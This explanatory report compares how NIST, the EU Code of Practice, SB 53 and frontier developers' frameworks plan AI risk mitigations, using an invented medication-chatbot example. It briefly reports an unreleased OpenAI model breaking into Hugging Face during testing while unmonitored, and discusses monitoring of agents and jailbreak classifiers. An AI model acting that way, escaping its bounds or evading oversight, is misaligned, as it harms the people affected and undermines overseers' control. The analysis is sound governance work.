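| Reporting and monitoring | Yes | Partly: points for extra tests | Partly: response to incidents |
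| Start and finish dates | No | No | No |

The last row is the most surprising, because a developer could follow all three texts and still have no document that would show a mitigation was late. The Code does set a deadline for the framework itself, which signatories must confirm at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Signatories must also describe in the Model Report how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and what new mitigations they intend to add, but they need not give a date for each mitigation.

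NIST suggests that organisations identify "risk response plans" and the resources and teams for them, but does not define what such a plan contains. It does recommend recording in the same plan any risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely mitigated. A reader can then see both what the organisation will do and what it will leave alone.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to ten topics:

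1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework
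7. securing unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing these processes internally
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

These descriptions do not have to be detailed. A developer could probably satisfy the fifth item by explaining that it brings in third parties when it sees a need. The law holds large developers to what they publish, so each specific sentence adds to their legal exposure.

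### Conditional commitments

A developer can commit in advance to a response if its models gain a certain ability, even though it cannot sensibly set a date for installing safeguards against an ability they do not have. Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to describe, at a high level, the mitigations that each of their risk tiers would require. They must also explain when they will run lighter tests between full assessments, and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached.

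A signatory may automate the lighter tests and can tie them to time, training compute, stages of development, the number of people with access, the compute a model uses to answer, or the tools it can use. Combining several of these makes sense, because a test every six months would miss a jump in ability in the second month, while a test at each doubling of training compute would miss what a model gains from a web browser. But testing more often can make the tests less thorough, which is why Anthropic lengthened its interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six in 2024.

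Signatories may give their forecasts as ranges or probabilities, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties. Probabilities are more useful than a single date because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that its model will reach the next tier by 1 April and a 50% chance by 1 October, and that the safeguards take five months to build. If it starts on 1 November, it will finish on 1 April and run a 10% risk of being late. If it waits until 1 May, the risk is 50%. In general, work that starts on date s and takes a time L will finish too late with probability

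P(T < s + L)

where T is the date on which the model reaches the tier. A developer that forecasts only "around October" might think that starting in May is safe.

Someone also has to notice that the condition has arisen. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on this model. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A commitment to monitor models above some level of ability would not have helped if OpenAI had judged this model to be below that level.

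The same summer, an OpenAI model may have reached a risk level before the company had updated its plan for that level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward), put its largest training run on hold and announced a rewrite of the framework. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in progress, for the safety documentation the company now wanted before frontier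 training continued. In early December, the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework was apparently still the latest one published.

The commitment had some effect, since OpenAI stopped part of its work. Whether the pause satisfied the rule depends on when the company had specified the safeguards, and the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI. If OpenAI had specified them in 2025, it could have built some of them before it needed them.

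Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to give early warning. When a model reaches one, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but it also lets a company respond to a real warning by just moving the threshold. An outsider would need the old threshold, the new one and the test results to tell the two cases apart.

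### Whose input a plan has to take in

NIST suggests consulting independent experts, staff from several disciplines, and individuals or community groups. It also advises organisations to ask users and other affected people how changes to a system, including its withdrawal, might harm them. Teams can easily overlook this harm because they may never hear from the people who relied on a feature they removed for safety.

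The Code requires more involvement from outside experts than from affected people. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators access to their models after release. The Code lists interviews with lay people, community consultations and regular dialogue with affected stakeholders only as examples of methods, so a signatory may choose others. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations, but does not require it to cover consultation with users or the public.

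The companies largely decide for themselves when to consult outsiders. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent expert opinions but does not have to. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed". Anthropic usually seeks comments from trusted outsiders on its Risk Reports, which are its regular public assessments of the dangers of its models.

Under the Code, a signatory must describe in its framework whether input from outside actors, including governments, influences its decisions to proceed, and by what process. It may answer that such input has no influence. In the Model Report, it must record whether such input informed the decision about that model and include any available reports from the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

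A good record of input includes who gave it, what they recommended, what the company changed and why it rejected the rest. "We consulted stakeholders" leaves out all of these details. Not all contact with users counts as input. If 92% of users rate the chat service's answers as helpful, the company has learnt little about wrong doses, because users can be satisfied with an answer that contains one.

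### A complete plan entry

The following entry deals with wrong doses, the largest group of unsafe answers in the medication example. All the details are invented.

| Part | Entry, written on 25 January |
|---|---|
| Risk | Wrong doses: about 1,200 of 1,000,000 answers a month |
| Response | Mitigate: a filter withholds doubtful answers and shows the official leaflet instead |
| Reasons | The filter should stop 900 wrong doses a month and withhold at most 5,000 safe answers. Refusing all questions about doses would stop more errors but withhold far more safe answers |
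| People | The head of product approves the plan and answers for the result. The lead engineer builds the filter. The chief pharmacist approves the tests |
| Actions and dates | 8 February: pharmacists finish the test set. 22 February: engineers test the filter. 3 March: they switch it on for all users. 3 April: first review |
| Resources | Two engineers for five weeks, with two more weeks in reserve; 85 hours of pharmacists' time a month |
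| Measures before launch | The filter stops at least 315 of 400 wrong doses and withholds at most 50 of 10,000 safe answers |
| Measure after launch | Pharmacists find no more than six wrong doses in a random 10,000 answers each month |
| Constraints | The filter reads only English and does not recognise drugs approved after 1 January |
| Reporting | The chief pharmacist sends the monthly count to the head of product and the safety committee |
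| Conditions | If a sample contains seven or more wrong doses, the on-call engineer switches all dose questions to leaflet text within 24 hours. If users ask more than 1,500,000 questions in a month, the head of product reviews the plan |
| Input | Six community pharmacists, 14 January: cover children's syrups first (adopted); have a person review every withheld answer (rejected: too slow for users). A carers' group, 20 January: show a helpline number with the leaflet (adopted) |
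| Remaining risk | About 300 wrong doses a month. The head of product accepts this until 3 June |

The limits in the entry allow for chance. The company wants a filter that stops 75% of wrong doses, which would be 300 of the 400 in the test, but it requires the filter to stop at least 315. A filter with a true rate below 75% would pass less than 5% of the time.

After launch, a monthly sample of 10,000 answers should contain about three wrong doses if the filter works and 12 if it has stopped working. If the alarm goes off at seven or more, a working filter will cause a false alarm in about 3% of months, and the sample will reveal a failed filter about 95% of the time. Gradual decline is harder to detect. If the filter comes to stop only half of the wrong doses, a sample should contain about six, and the chance of finding seven or more in any one month is only 39%, so the safety committee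 would have to watch the trend over several months.

The 400 wrong doses in the first test are another weak point. In ordinary use only 0.12% of answers contain one, so the pharmacists would have to read more than 300,000 answers to find 400. They would instead write questions designed to make the model fail, and a filter might do better or worse on these than on real users' questions. The monthly sample partly makes up for this because it comes from real use.

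If the entry were shortened to "improve the safety of medical answers in the first quarter", the engineers might still do the same work and build an equally good filter. But if the filter failed, the plan would not require anyone to switch it off, and the company could still report in April that it had met its goal.

### How specific the companies' frameworks are

The published frameworks are less exact than this entry. A fair comparison needs a risk they all cover, such as a model helping someone make a known biological or chemical weapon. METR compared twelve company policies and found that they all use capability thresholds, at which a company must add new mitigations. The policies therefore differ in how exactly they describe the threshold and what the company must do when a model reaches it.

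Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy as current (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's framework remains in effect until the company finishes rewriting it. Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists version 3.1 as the newest.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
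|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | The model reaches a tracked or critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |
| Measures | Classifiers, access controls for trusted users, adversarial testing, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls | Security controls and safeguards against misuse, with examples in an appendix | Measures such as safety training and monitoring; the company may choose the details when a model reaches the level |
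| Required strength | Classifiers at least as robust as the company's first "Constitutional Classifiers" | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Enough to make the remaining risk acceptable |
| Timing | Already in place, to be kept up | Before outside release | Before outside release, for measures against misuse |

Anthropic is the most specific about measures. It names them and requires them to be at least as strong as the classifiers it first used to screen users' prompts and the model's answers. The company can therefore replace a classifier as long as the protection doesn't get weaker, but outsiders can check this only if Anthropic publishes comparable tests of the old and new versions.

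OpenAI is more exact about procedure. For each way the harm could occur, staff must identify safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and a threshold it must meet. They record these in a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews. The report could be as precise as the medication entry, but the framework does not include the thresholds, and OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes.

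Google DeepMind commits to the least in advance, explaining that it cannot always anticipate which mitigations will suit models beyond the current frontier. It does require a safety case for a model at a critical level, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the lower "tracked" levels that this version introduced but criticises its reliance on internal judgement. None of the frameworks gives a figure for this risk, such as the share of dangerous requests that a classifier must stop.

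The companies also differ in how far their safeguards depend on competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its protection stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind considers rival models when deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable, reasoning that its own release adds little risk if similar models with few mitigations are already available. Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For weapons of this kind, it expects to meet both standards but does not guarantee that it will meet its industry-wide recommendations.

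Regulators may also enforce different documents from these. Anthropic addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) likewise wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. A company could therefore depart from its best-known safety document without violating the one it wrote for regulators.

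### Vague plans and rigid plans

If a plan is vague enough, nobody can show that the company has broken it. If OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk and also decides what is sufficient, almost any safeguards will pass. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, makes this objection, saying that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

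The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, seems to make the opposite complaint, that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. Both criticisms can be right, because OpenAI clearly defines the risks it tracks but is vague about how much protection they require. A danger outside its categories may get no safeguards under the framework.

Developers reply that exact rules go out of date, and Anthropic's first year under its policy partly supports them. The 2023 version was specific enough for the company to identify its own violations. In a review from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy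 required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and said that the three extra days had produced better evaluations. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way of tracking compliance.

A critic can point out that in the same episode the exact deadline worked, because it revealed a breach, and that Anthropic then doubled the interval and replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement. Anthropic had a good reason to replace the buffer, since nobody could measure it reliably. But a similar lapse would be harder to detect under the general requirement.

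According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic made its larger retreat in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped this as a general promise. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still commits to delaying in some cases, for example when it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and no strong argument yet that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

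The commitment to pause was clear but had become, in Anthropic's view, too burdensome for one company to keep alone. This reason differs from obsolescence, which calls for a better test. Anthropic also found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may disagree widely about what makes such an argument good.

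For many risks, a company can avoid both problems by committing to a result and leaving the method open. The medication entry requires the filter to stop 75% of wrong doses, and engineers may replace its software every week as long as it still meets that target. This works because pharmacists can recognise and count wrong doses. Nobody can count the biological attacks that a safeguard prevented, so developers have to commit to a substitute measure, such as how many hours skilled testers need to get past the classifiers. Substitute measures can also go out of date, so even a good plan needs a way to revise it.

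Version numbers and published lists of changes let readers track revisions to a plan and judge a company's decision by the rules in force when the company made it. For every update, the Code requires a version number, the date and an explanation of how and why the signatory changed its framework. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026, and for most of them it publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous version.

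Anthropic similarly commits either to keep its mitigations consistent with their description in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy deviations. The company can then respond quickly to a new kind of attack, even if that means departing from the description, and readers should eventually learn what changed.

These requirements don't prevent a company from weakening its commitments. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders in general. Until then the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. Its stated reason, published in a dated list of changes, was that the dangers in question were more likely to come from a jailbreak available to many users than from the few employees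 capable of stealing a model. Readers may find that convincing, or they may suspect that the company adjusted the standard to fit what it could achieve in time. Without the dated list, few people outside Anthropic would have known about the change.

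## People, money and computing power for risk reduction

The plan entry for wrong doses sets aside 85 hours of pharmacists' time a month and two engineers for five weeks. In the first half of MANAGE 2.1, NIST calls on organisations to take into account the resources required to manage AI risks.

A company can plan resources for risk reduction by estimating what a measure will need before committing to it, and by checking later that the people responsible have those resources. NIST seems to want both, since it suggests recording whether the organisation has a way to tell if its teams are "empowered and resourced". A company that only estimates could record that its pharmacists need 85 hours for a measure and then give them only 20.

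An estimate can also show that a plan won't work. The pharmacists have to read 10,000 answers a month, so in 85 hours they can spend about 31 seconds on each. That may be enough if most answers mention no dose. But if each answer takes two minutes to check, they will get through only 2,550. A sample of that size should contain about three wrong doses when the filter has failed and fewer than one when it works. Even if the company lowers the alarm threshold to three wrong doses, it will detect a failed filter only about 59% of the time, compared with 95% under the original plan. Reading all 10,000 answers would take 333 hours, or about two full-time pharmacists.

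### Systems that need special attention

NIST suggests that organisations work out how to allocate resources for managing risks in four kinds of system:

- systems they consider high-risk
- systems that update themselves
- systems that learned without ground truth, meaning examples with known correct answers
- systems with high uncertainty, or for which risk management is insufficient

NIST doesn't explain this choice, but the reasons are fairly clear. If a system updates itself, test results from March may not hold in April, so the company has to keep paying for tests. If there are no known correct answers to compare outputs against, experts have to judge the outputs one by one. And when a risk is highly uncertain, the company needs money to measure it before it can sensibly decide how much to spend on reducing it.

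General-purpose models are hard to place on this list. They first learn by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, which supplies the correct word each time but doesn't mark which medical advice is correct. NIST lists this training, called self-supervised learning, as a feature of self-updating systems, although a model with fixed weights doesn't change while people use it. Nearly every general-purpose model probably fits at least one of the four descriptions, so the list does little to help a developer divide a budget between its models. NIST also advises organisations to allocate resources by risk tolerance, which is more useful here, and to document those decisions.

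### Responsibilities and resources under the EU Code

Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more detailed. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define responsibilities for systemic risk at all levels of the organisation. They can choose their own structure, but the Code presumes that they comply if they adopt the following one.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it | In a small firm |
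|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent body | One board member may be enough |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them | The same |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | At least one executive |
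| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's processes are adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | The board reviews the processes periodically |

Separating ownership from monitoring is the most important part, because an executive whose bonus depends on a launch has a reason to overlook problems with it. In the medication plan, the head of product owns the risk and the chief pharmacist does much of the monitoring. If the pharmacist reports to the head of product, the separation is weak. The plan also assigns nobody to assurance. The Code's provision for small firms doesn't repeat the rule that the monitoring executive must stay out of research and products, so one person at a small firm could apparently both own and monitor a risk.

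Under Measure 8.2, management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. Access to information is easy to forget, but pharmacists reviewing a filter, for example, can't judge it without seeing the answers it withheld, however many hours they are paid for. Safety tests often have to compete for computing power, since they may need the same chips as training runs and paying customers.

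The Code sets no minimum for people, money or computing power. It requires resources to be "appropriate" for the systemic risks, which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating them. A signatory therefore can't show that its spending is appropriate just by pointing to its revenue or to what competitors spend.

In addition to the simpler structure, small and medium-sized firms and the slightly larger "small mid-caps" may give less detail in their Model Reports, which can save staff time. They can also ask the AI Office for help with giving outside evaluators access to their models. But neither Measure 8.2 nor the rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk contains an exception for them.

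Outsiders can find out who is responsible for reducing risk more easily than what staff, money and computing power those people have. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers with the Code's requirements in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). It described in some detail who makes and reviews decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could not tell which leadership team was responsible at Meta and found no oversight body in xAI's framework. The only staffing figure in the comparison came from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which reported 20 to 30 full-time technical employees on safety teams. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many models those employees cover and how many people work on everything else.

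Some of these frameworks have changed since, but the gap remains in at least one newer document. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names the board of the company's Irish subsidiary as the body that oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, but gives no figures for staff, budget or computing power. The AI Office should learn somewhat more, because Model Reports must describe the access and other resources given to evaluation teams. The Code does not require a similar description for the people who build and run the mitigations.

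### What safeguards have cost in practice

Anthropic's classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons, have the best-documented costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype, which put robustness first, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The researchers then added more examples of harmless content, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifier models. The improved version, which screened only for chemical weapons, added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on the cost of the text processed. It also refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations.

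The increase amounts to only 19 conversations, and Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes it as not statistically significant. When the researchers also applied the improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. Widening a filter's scope can evidently block many harmless answers.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a design that needs less computing power. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. They tested this in a shadow deployment, which runs a system alongside the live service to see what it would do. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for refusal. Anthropic's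 *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation, though Anthropic calculated this for the traffic of a different model, Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic presents the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the two figures come from different models, periods and samples. When Cunningham and colleagues compared several systems directly, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop was about a third. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The larger improvement was in computing, as the final design used only 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation needed. The 0.05% includes any harmful queries that the system was right to flag, so the share of harmless queries refused may be lower.

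OpenAI has published larger figures for other kinds of safeguard, including a model that reads the company's written safety policies and reasons about whether content breaks them. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that this reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some launches, but doesn't explain how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so 16% is probably a peak. Like Anthropic, it saves computing power in some areas by using small classifiers to select what the larger model examines.

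OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that expanded monitoring of models at work inside the company uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, with large differences between workloads. A spokesperson said that the figure reflects internal research and that customers will not pay for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored a third, monitoring would add nearly 7% to the company's total computing.

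These percentages have different bases. A safeguard that takes 16% of the total leaves 84% for everything else, so it adds 16 ÷ 84, or about 19%, to the rest. The last column of the table gives all four figures as a percentage added to the rest.

| Safeguard | Published figure | Added to every 100 units of other computing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's improved classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% on top of the model's cost | 23.7 |
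| Anthropic's newer classifiers, 2026 | Roughly 1% on top of the model's cost | 1 |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning, 2025 | Up to 16% of the total | Up to 19 |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, 2026 | Roughly 20% of the computing monitored | 20 |

OpenAI's two safeguards therefore cost about the same at their published levels. The table can't show which safeguard is the best value, because they guard against different things. A weapons classifier has a narrower job than a monitor that checks hours of an agent's work for any unauthorised action.

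Developers publish less about staff time. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams when monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This requires somebody to be available at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post in shifts takes more than four people working 40 hours each. On-call rotas need less working time, but the total depends on how often the alarm goes off, which OpenAI does not say.

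Outside testers can be cheap by comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates from usage logs and a survey that participants in the programme testing Anthropic's prototype worked 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid them $95,000, or about $20 an hour. This excludes the cost of the Anthropic staff who selected the testers and judged their reports.

Delays may hurt a developer more than the people, money or computing power that risk reduction requires. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting its new security standards, and in August 2026 a significant number of its Astra workloads were still on hold.

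The Code acknowledges that methods which reduce a danger while keeping a model's useful abilities take more technical effort than blunter ones. Without that extra effort, the easy way to make a filter robust is to have it refuse too much, as Anthropic's early prototype did, and this mostly affects users. A company with a small safety budget may therefore leave its users with more refusals as well as more risk.

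### Whether a shortage of resources excuses a serious risk

NIST allows a company to rank risks for treatment by its available resources (MANAGE 1.2). But it also lists mitigation that is "beyond the organization's capacity" among the situations in which the company may need to switch a system off (MANAGE 2.4).

The two are compatible if resources affect only the order of the work. Suppose the company's two engineers can build a filter for wrong doses or one for drug interactions by March, but not both. They can reasonably start with wrong doses. Having too few engineers doesn't make the unsafe answers less dangerous, so the service may keep answering questions about interactions in the meantime only if 600 unsafe answers a month is within the company's risk tolerance.

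A company has no duty to do the impossible, so it isn't at fault for not building a second filter if both its engineers are fully occupied. But it usually has another option. It could refer users to the official leaflet for all interaction questions, which takes much less engineering, or stop answering those questions. A company that says it lacks the resources to make a service safe often means that it lacks the resources to do so while offering the service in its present form.

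Budgets are also partly a matter of choice. Some shortages are outside a company's control, such as a lack of specialists who can recognise instructions for a new biological weapon. But if a company employs 200 people on a product and two on its safety, management created the shortage. Outsiders need both staffing figures to see this, and developers rarely publish them.

A lack of resources is a better excuse for keeping a risky model running when switching it off would also cause harm. If nurses rely on a dosing tool and have no substitute, withdrawing it overnight could cause more errors than running it for another two weeks with a pharmacist checking every dose. NIST recommends backup systems and procedures that limit such disruption. But the excuse weakens with time, because a company that lacked staff in March could have hired some by September.

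Small firms can also argue that if a start-up has to meet the same safety limit as a company with billions in revenue, only the largest companies may be able to offer AI services, and users would lose the benefits of competition. This problem is partly offset because small firms often create less risk. At the example's error rate, a service that receives 10,000 medication questions a month produces 20 unsafe answers, compared with 2,000 for the larger service, so it can justify spending less on reducing them. Having fewer users doesn't justify spending less on a model that could help build a weapon, because a single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

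### "Technically feasible" and "grossly disproportionate"

The EU AI Act limits the design measures required for high-risk systems to what is "technically feasible". Read literally, this depends on whether a measure can work, not on what it costs. The word "reasonably" in Article 9(3) may allow companies to consider cost, but the Act doesn't specify how much expense is reasonable, so a company can't tell from the text when it may stop spending on safety.

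British safety law explicitly lets companies consider the resources needed to reduce a risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, expects companies to reduce many risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The standard interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. In the passages that HSE quotes, the court weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The mine owner could refuse that sacrifice only if it was in "gross disproportion" to the risk, and the greater the risk, the less weight the sacrifice carried.

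The test is designed to favour safety, so a company can't refuse a measure just because it costs somewhat more than it is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly proportionate.

For less obvious cases, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses the test as arithmetic. A company may refuse a measure only if

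C ÷ B > D

where C is the cost of the measure, B the value of the harm it would prevent, and D a disproportion factor of 1 or more. With D at 1, this is an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. A higher D requires the company to spend more than the benefit is worth.

Suppose a firm is considering adding a check for kidney disease to its hospital dosing tool. The check would cost £600,000 a year, including installation, operation and maintenance, and would stop 3,600 wrong doses a year. Nurses already catch most of these, but one in 200 reaches a patient and leads to a longer hospital stay. The check would therefore prevent 18 longer stays a year, which the firm values at £10,000 each. The figures are invented.

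| Calculation | Cost (C) | Harm prevented (B) | C ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check alone | £600,000 | 18 stays: £180,000 | 3.3 |
| After saving £60,000 in pharmacists' time | £540,000 | 18 stays: £180,000 | 3.0 |
| After delays lengthen three other patients' stays | £540,000 | 15 stays: £150,000 | 3.6 |

The last row follows HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which requires a company to subtract any risk that a measure transfers to other people from the measure's benefits. An ordinary comparison would reject the check because it costs 3.6 times the value of its benefits. If the disproportion factor is 5, the firm has to install it. A literal reading of "technically feasible" would also require the check, even if it cost £60 million and the money could prevent far more harm elsewhere in the hospital.

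The British test is more sensible about cost but depends heavily on estimates. If only one wrong dose in 300 leads to a longer stay, the check prevents 12 longer stays but causes three, for a net of nine. The ratio of cost to benefit then rises to 6, above the factor of 5, and the firm may refuse the check. The result changes at a rate of about one in 260, and few firms could measure the rate that precisely. HSE therefore recommends testing how the result changes under different assumptions, particularly when a company uses the calculation to argue against a measure. The choice of factor matters just as much, because with a factor of 3 the firm could refuse the check even on its original figures.

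The firm's finances do not affect the result. HSE will not consider the size and financial position of the company responsible for the risk, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's training slides on ALARP (2019). If the test requires the check and the firm in the example earns only £300,000 a year, the firm has to find a cheaper measure that works as well, charge hospitals more, or withdraw the tool.

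## Comparing alternatives, including not using AI

A company that finds a safeguard too expensive may have a cheaper way to prevent the same harm, possibly without AI. The second half of MANAGE 2.1 therefore calls on organisations to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods". MANAGE 1.1 covers the more basic decision of whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead at all. NIST explains that AI may not be the right solution for a given task, and describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice.

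The word "viable" excludes alternatives that couldn't do the job. Pharmacists on a telephone line might answer medication questions more safely than a model, but a million calls a month at five minutes each would take about 500 of them working full time. NIST also suggests considering semi-automated methods and changes in procedure, and keeping a catalogue of designs that failed. If a drug database failed in 2024 because it covered too few medicines, recording the reason lets staff check later whether it still applies.

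### Four different comparisons

A company has four comparisons to make, and the result of one is weak evidence about the others. A company that had compared only two filters could still truthfully report that it considered alternatives.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI or no AI | The task people need done | The model, or a lookup in a drug database |
| One model or design or another | The task and the use of AI | A model that writes answers freely, or one that only quotes official leaflets |
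| One mitigation or another | The model and the way people reach it | A filter, or a warning label |
| One form of release or another | The model | A hosted service, or weights that anyone can download |

A filter may prevent far more harm than a warning label, but using a database instead of AI may still be better than using the filtered model. A model that is safe enough as a hosted service may be dangerous as a download, because users can run it without the filter.

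A fair comparison between AI and a non-AI alternative needs the best version of each. If a company compares a carefully built database with its unfiltered model, the database will look better than it should. This is a risk of deciding first whether to use AI, which seems natural because a decision against AI makes the remaining comparisons unnecessary.

Some designs fall between AI and no AI. A model could pick the drug database entry that matches the user's question, and the service could then print that entry unchanged. The model can no longer invent a dose, but it can still confuse two drugs with similar names. The company should treat this as a different AI design and test it for that error.

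### The medication service with and without AI

Suppose the company has three options for handling its 1,000,000 medication questions a month. Option A keeps the model and adds a filter that replaces doubtful answers with expert-approved replies. The filter covers every type of unsafe answer, not just wrong doses. It reduces unsafe answers from 2,000 to 300 and costs $60,000 a month.

Option B replaces the model with a drug database lookup that costs $25,000 a month. The lookup answers 700,000 questions, 70 of them (0.01%) unsafely, and does not answer the other 300,000. Option C refuses every medication question and costs nothing to run.

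People who are turned away still have a question, and some will get unsafe advice elsewhere. If q is the share of them to whom this happens, the monthly totals are:

- A: 300
- B: 70 + 300,000 × q
- C: 1,000,000 × q

| Option | Monthly cost | Unsafe answers from the service | Total if q is 0.1% | Total if q is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: model with filter | $60,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| B: database | $25,000 | 70 | 370 | 130 |
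| C: refuse | $0 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |

A company that counts only its own answers will prefer C, then B, then A. If people get unsafe advice elsewhere at a rate (q) of 0.1%, the order reverses. At 0.02%, B is best and A is worst. Only the baseline, meaning what happens to people without the service, differs between the last two columns. Refusing is best if q is below 0.01%, the database is best between 0.01% and about 0.077%, and the filtered model is best above that.

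The baseline also affects how much the company pays to prevent each unsafe answer. At 0.1%, B prevents 630 more unsafe answers than C, at about $40 each. Moving from B to A prevents another 70 for an extra $35,000, or $500 each. Comparing A directly with C hides this higher cost because the average is only about $86. If one in 200 of the answers prevented could have killed someone, as in the original 2,000, moving from B to A costs $100,000 per potentially fatal answer prevented. At 0.02%, B prevents 70 more unsafe answers than C, at about $357 each, and A is a worse choice than B because it costs more and leaves 170 more unsafe answers.

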